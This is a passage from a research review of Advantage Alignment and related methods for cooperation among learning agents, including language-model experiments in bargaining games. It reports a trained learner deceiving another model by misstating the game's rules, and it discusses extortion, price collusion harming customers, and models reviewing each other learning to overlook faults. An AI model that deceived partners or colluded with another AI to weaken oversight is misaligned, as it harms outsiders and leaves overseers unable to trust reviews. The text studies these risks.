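The lead is large, but 1.63 is the score of the best of 10 training runs. Duque and colleagues selected that run following the protocol of a Melting Pot contest, then evaluated the resulting agent 100 times. The repeated evaluations make that agent's score more precise, but they don't show how a typical run would do.

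The outcome also depended heavily on β. At 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, agents guarded a bush, zapped anyone who approached and picked its apples with moderate restraint. At 2, most runs produced agents that moved along fixed paths and left some apples on every bush. These agents earned the most as a group, but they did poorly in the tests with exploiters. The winning score came from the agents that guarded bushes, so it reflects a choice of β as well as a choice among training runs.

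This pattern is consistent with the update. With a small β, the agent's own advantage dominates, and the next apple is worth more to it than a healthy bush. A larger β gives more weight to what happens to the other six agents, as long as the agent's own past has gone well. That favours leaving apples to regrow, but agents that show no restraint can also reach the apples left behind. The rotating agents could not keep the benefits of their restraint for those who shared it, whereas bush-guarders could because they drove others away.

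The many-player formula may add to the problem, because it doesn't let agents punish the two exploiters alone. The agents also trained only with copies of themselves, so if they had all learned restraint, they would have had little practice against greedy players. The best result in this game therefore came from behavior closer to defending territory than to tit-for-tat.

### InvestESG: companies and investors under climate risk

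In 2026, Duque and colleagues applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, companies decide what share of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought can each destroy some of the companies' capital. The probability of each kind of event in year t is

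P = μt / (1 + αλU) + P₀

Here U is the companies' total spending on mitigation so far, λ is how effective that spending is, μ is how fast the risk grows, and P₀ is the initial risk. Duque and colleagues added the factor α, which is 1 in the original simulation.

They added it because the original did not behave like a social dilemma. Even when investors cared about almost nothing except companies' environmental records, total wealth and mitigation barely changed. They proved that, in a simplified version, a dilemma exists when mitigation is of intermediate effectiveness. Below that range, mitigation is not worth paying for even collectively, and above it, selfish companies will pay for it themselves. They then tried values of 1, 50, 70 and 100 in the full simulation and chose 70, where investors' environmental preferences made a clear difference.

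This choice makes the simulation a better dilemma but a less realistic picture of climate policy. InvestESG's designers set λ so that meeting the 1.5°C target would take $2.3 trillion of mitigation a year. With α at 70, about $33 billion a year, one seventieth as much, has the same effect on risk.

With this setting, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than PPO agents, including those with environmentally minded investors. The Advantage Alignment agents reached the same final climate risk while spending the least on mitigation. Their companies shared the cost and spent mainly when risk peaked, whereas PPO companies spent erratically throughout. Capital was also spread more evenly.

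Oddly, the selfish PPO agents spent more on mitigation than the Advantage Alignment agents. In a dilemma where companies free-ride on each other, selfish learners would be expected to spend too little. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from better timing and coordination rather than from getting reluctant companies to contribute.

Agents trained on summed rewards failed here to find the policies that maximise the total when there were more than two companies and two investors. In the Negotiation Game they had done badly because outsiders exploited them, but here there were no outsiders. Advantage Alignment kept finding a good solution as the number of agents grew. Duque and colleagues suggest that agents trained on summed rewards struggle to work out how much each agent contributed to the total, and they credit Advantage Alignment's success partly to its early bias towards cooperation.

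The main comparison with PPO is uneven, however, because the Advantage Alignment companies all shared one network and the investors shared another, while each PPO agent had its own. Duque and colleagues found that sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable but hurt PPO, so they compared the better version of each. That is a reasonable way to compare each method's best results, but it makes the cause of the difference harder to identify. Companies that run the same network will tend to act alike in similar circumstances, which could itself help them share costs and attract similar amounts of investment. The experiment also does not show what would happen if a company with its own network and learning rule joined the market.

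## Tests with language models, and what they mean for cooperation between AI systems

The agents described so far were small networks that learned each game from scratch. Language models start with tendencies learned from human text and from training to be helpful, so they might cooperate without any special method. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested whether they do in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Three of these researchers also worked on the original method.

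The tests used three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The prompts call the moves A and B and never name the game, so that a model can't just recall the right strategy. Another, Split No-Comm, is a text version of the Negotiation Game, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each player values each kind of item at 1 or 10, and both know all the values.

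Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The players divide ten coins, and each holds a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both request a number of coins at the same time. Afterwards both see the hands and the requests, so any lie is exposed before the next round.

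The players do best if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take all ten. That is worth 100 to one player and nothing to the other, an average of 50 each. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

Ordinary training made every model greedy in all three games. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each attempt against other attempts by the same model. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than players get when both defect, then drifted towards defection. The models therefore started with some inclination to cooperate, which training removed. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands, then both asked for all the coins.

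### Adapting the method

Advantage Alignment normally uses critics to estimate advantages, but critics have often worked badly for language models. Piche and colleagues replaced them with groups of games that share the same random events, such as which hand each player holds. An agent's advantage in a round is its discounted reward from that round to the end of the game, minus the average over the same rounds in the group's other games. This requires only complete games and avoids sampling many continuations from every point in a conversation, which would take far too much compute.

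The shortcut makes the method follow the theory less closely. By the later rounds, the games in a group have diverged, so their average no longer measures what the agent could expect from its present situation. The advantage from an early round also includes rewards from later rounds, so the sum that is meant to record how the game has gone so far also reflects what happened afterwards.

The agent played half its games against its current self and half against earlier versions, to vary the opponents. Storing many complete language models would take a lot of memory, so the training changed only adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a fixed model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. A training run took between 6 and 48 hours on one H100 graphics processor, depending on the game, about as long as ordinary GRPO took.

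Piche and colleagues set the alignment weight β to the smallest value that reliably kept agents from becoming greedy, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β was too large, agents could increase the alignment term by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### Results in the splitting games

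The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents trained with ordinary GRPO (the greedy agents), agents trained on summed rewards, and agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

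The Advantage Alignment agents captured most of the benefits of cooperation and left a greedy opponent little to gain. The last column matters more than the one before it because retaliating barely raises an agent's own score. An agent that always let the higher-value player have the coins would get 25 against an opponent that always asked for everything. But retaliating cuts the greedy agent's reward from about 50 to 30, which is less than it could earn by cooperating. The summed-reward agents got less than 25, so they must sometimes have given up coins they valued more than their opponent did.

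Two of the eight training runs behind the 41.6 average produced agents that were always greedy, so the other six must have averaged about 46. The two failed runs also make the method look better in the third column, because greedy agents are hard to exploit.

Against summed-reward agents, which cooperate unconditionally, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 and their partners earned 37.1. Piche and colleagues describe this as partial exploitation. But the two failed runs may explain the gap. If the agents from those runs treated these partners as ordinary greedy agents do, the agents from the other six runs earned about 43 and their partners about 44, so the successful agents may not have exploited anyone in this game.

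In Split No-Comm, two perfect cooperators would get 127.5 each and two defectors would get 82.5. The Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 when paired with themselves. Against a constant defector, they got 82.0 to its 86.5, while an unconditional cooperator got 68.3 to the defector's 141.7. Against unconditional cooperators, the Advantage Alignment agents got 134 and their partners got 102.7. The two failed runs explain only part of this gap. By the same calculation, the other six averaged about 131 to their partners' 114, so even the successful agents seem to have taken somewhat more than their share from partners that never retaliated.

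Piche and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three runs for each change:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No grouping of games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Removing only the alignment term (bottom row) made every run greedy, even with the earlier opponents still in place. This is the clearest evidence that the term itself produces cooperation. The other two changes each mattered in only one game. Without earlier opponents, all three Split No-Comm runs became greedy, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time if each run had a one-in-four chance of failing. Grouping mattered in Trust-and-Split, where chance has a large effect on rewards and comparing games with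 the same hands removes much of that noise.

A much easier alternative is to tell a model to play tit-for-tat. Such prompts worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

### A new learner against a frozen agent

In the test closest to real opponent shaping, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them in Trust-and-Split with ordinary GRPO. The new agents were trained only to maximize their own reward, and they learned to cooperate because greedy play did not increase that reward.

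Other models did not have this effect. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a learner began to profit from exploitation after about 50 training steps. One of the learner's tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should have them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of checking them. In a single run, GPT-5 nano was manipulated in the same way.

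The comparison shows how easily a learner can find a weakness in a fixed partner. But it was uneven, because the Advantage Alignment agents had trained on this game, while the OpenAI models had not and ran with low reasoning effort. The OpenAI models also date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would play. Another agent trained on the game would be a more useful control.

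The frozen agent also did not learn, so this does not test shaping between two agents that both keep learning. But the frozen agent's fixed strategy made cooperation the learner's best reply, which could be enough for many purposes.

The results may also depend on the model. When Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with Qwen's settings, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Settings chosen for Olmo3 might have prevented this. In the failed Qwen runs, the agents also increasingly failed to follow the required format, and the probabilities used to generate text drifted away from those used in training. Some of the unreliability may therefore be an engineering problem rather than a fault in the alignment term.

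### Other routes to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents COALA-PG, which, like M-FOS, trains an agent over many games while its partner learns between them. The partner learns from a batch of parallel games, so one action can affect all the games that follow. COALA-PG therefore credits the action with later rewards from the whole batch. It doesn't need the partner's parameters or rewards.

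COALA-PG agents learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Cooperation also emerged when agents trained against a mixture of naive learners and other COALA-PG agents, but not when all their partners were COALA-PG agents. Agents had a reason to escape mutual defection when they met naive learners, and to stop extorting when they met partners that resisted it.

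In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents played half their games against one another and half against partners with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Because the agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced, they had to work out its strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and when they tried to extort one another, they again ended up cooperating. If the agents knew the partner's identity in advance, or trained only with each other, they defected.

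Cooperation seems to depend on the variety of partners. Piche and colleagues' agents also met different opponents, but these were all earlier versions of themselves, and the agents still became greedy without the alignment term. Random strategies include some that reward cooperation, while a population that is becoming greedy soon loses such partners. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to language models because these already adapt to what they read, but they tested it only on small networks in the prisoner's dilemma.

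ShapeLLM applies long-horizon shaping to language models directly. Garcia Segura and colleagues had one copy of Gemma-2-2b, the shaper, play five successive 20-round games against another copy that learned after each game. The shaper received a running count of past outcomes and updated itself only after all five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up with 3.96 points a round and the learner with 0.10, although the learner could have secured at least 1 by always defecting.

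The same algorithm produced cooperation when the shaper's interests favoured it. In Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if they trust each other to go after the larger prey, each player's average reward rose from 1.30 to 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma that rewarded the shaper most for mutual cooperation, both players cooperated. But when the shaper's reward was the sum of both payoffs, the shaper cooperated while the other player defected.

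### Whose rewards does the agent need to know?

Duque and colleagues developed Advantage Alignment because they expect AI systems to act for people whose interests partly conflict. Their original paper calls for agents that can align their interests with one another on their own, and gives climate change as an example of how hard this is for people. Piche and colleagues point to a smaller case in which AI companies' web crawlers, competing for training data, overloaded small code-hosting sites without anyone having to intend it. Piche and colleagues' experiments support the worry, since ordinary training on individual reward was enough to make every model greedy.

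One objection is that the training needs access to the other agents' rewards or advantages. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* that such access is often unrealistic and builds some cooperation into the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a remedy is unlikely to work if it requires independent, self-interested developers to adopt the same learning algorithm or change their agents' objectives.

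Advantage Alignment needs other agents' rewards during training, but this is a limited obstacle because a developer can train an agent against copies of itself, whose rewards the developer knows. After training, the language model uses only its own observations. One company could therefore release a reciprocal agent without its rivals' help, and the frozen-agent experiment suggests that selfish learners might adapt to it.

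The difficulty returns if the rivals want something different from the simulated partners, or if the agent has to keep learning after release. Asking rivals to report their rewards would not solve it, because they could gain by exaggerating. If an agent doubled its reported advantages, the alignment term would give its interests twice the weight. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the same incentive to misreport in institutions that rely on people's stated preferences. Trust-and-Split avoids most of this problem by revealing the hands after every round, but few real negotiations include such a disclosure.

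Morri and colleagues propose estimating the other player's interests by swapping roles. Their agent predicts how the other player will respond, then uses its own value estimates to judge the outcome from the other player's position. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own value and another that subtracts it, and switches between them depending on how the other player behaves. A single such agent could induce ordinary learners to cooperate. But the method assumes that both players have the same actions and the same kind of stake in the game, which would not be true of a buyer and a seller.

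DUOS, the learned update rule from Lee and colleagues, also uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs after training. But during self-play training, each agent received credit for the average of both agents' rewards, so the rule's cooperation with copies of itself is partly due to this reward sharing.

### Extortion and fairness

Reciprocity protects an agent from constant defectors, but it doesn't guarantee a fair division. Advantages are measured relative to expectations, so an agent used to taking most of the gains could register an even split as bad treatment, and the alignment term would push it to retaliate. Hammond and colleagues note that parties can divide a resource in many ways and may come into conflict if their demands are incompatible. The language-model tests could not reveal this problem between two Advantage Alignment agents, because each agent met only a copy of itself,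 which had learned the same idea of a normal share.

Punishment is also hard to remove from Advantage Alignment, which depends on it to deter exploitation. Hammond and colleagues suggest training AI agents to be less vengeful, while Dafoe and colleagues point out that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation. The aim would therefore have to be limited punishment that ends when the partner cooperates again. The Advantage Alignment agent behaved this way in one published Trust-and-Split game.

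The larger danger is that better tools for influencing other learners also make extortion easier. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill would probably do more good than harm. They reason that cooperation benefits those who take part, and that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both improve.

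The COALA-PG experiments give some support to this argument, since two extorters pushed each other into cooperation. ShapeLLM shows what can happen when only one agent can shape the other's learning. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how evenly developers spread these methods, and an agent from a leading company may often deal with much weaker ones. Meulemans and colleagues also found that extorters do not always end up cooperating. When LOLA agents looked many learning steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

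### Cooperation against outsiders

Even a fair and stable agreement between two agents can harm someone else. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and note that a system may learn to collude simply because collusion benefits it. They cite German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. *Colosseum* (2026) addresses how to audit for collusion in groups of AI agents that are supposed to cooperate.

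Advantage Alignment would fit such a market well. For two competing sellers, charging a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Reciprocal agents would keep prices high as long as both did, and answer a price cut with another. Neither agent's advantages include the customers' losses, so the update does not penalize those losses. None of the Advantage Alignment experiments included a third party in this position.

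The same concern applies to AI safety methods that rely on systems not cooperating, such as having one model look for faults in another. If two models reviewed each other's work repeatedly and each received more reward when the other was lenient, training for reciprocity could teach them to overlook each other's mistakes.

Counting the outsiders as extra players would only partly solve the problem. With the many-player formula, sellers' agents would avoid hurting customers while business was going well. After a price war, however, the sum of the sellers' agents' past advantages could be negative, and the formula would favour actions that made customers worse off. The sellers would also have little reason to count customers as players.
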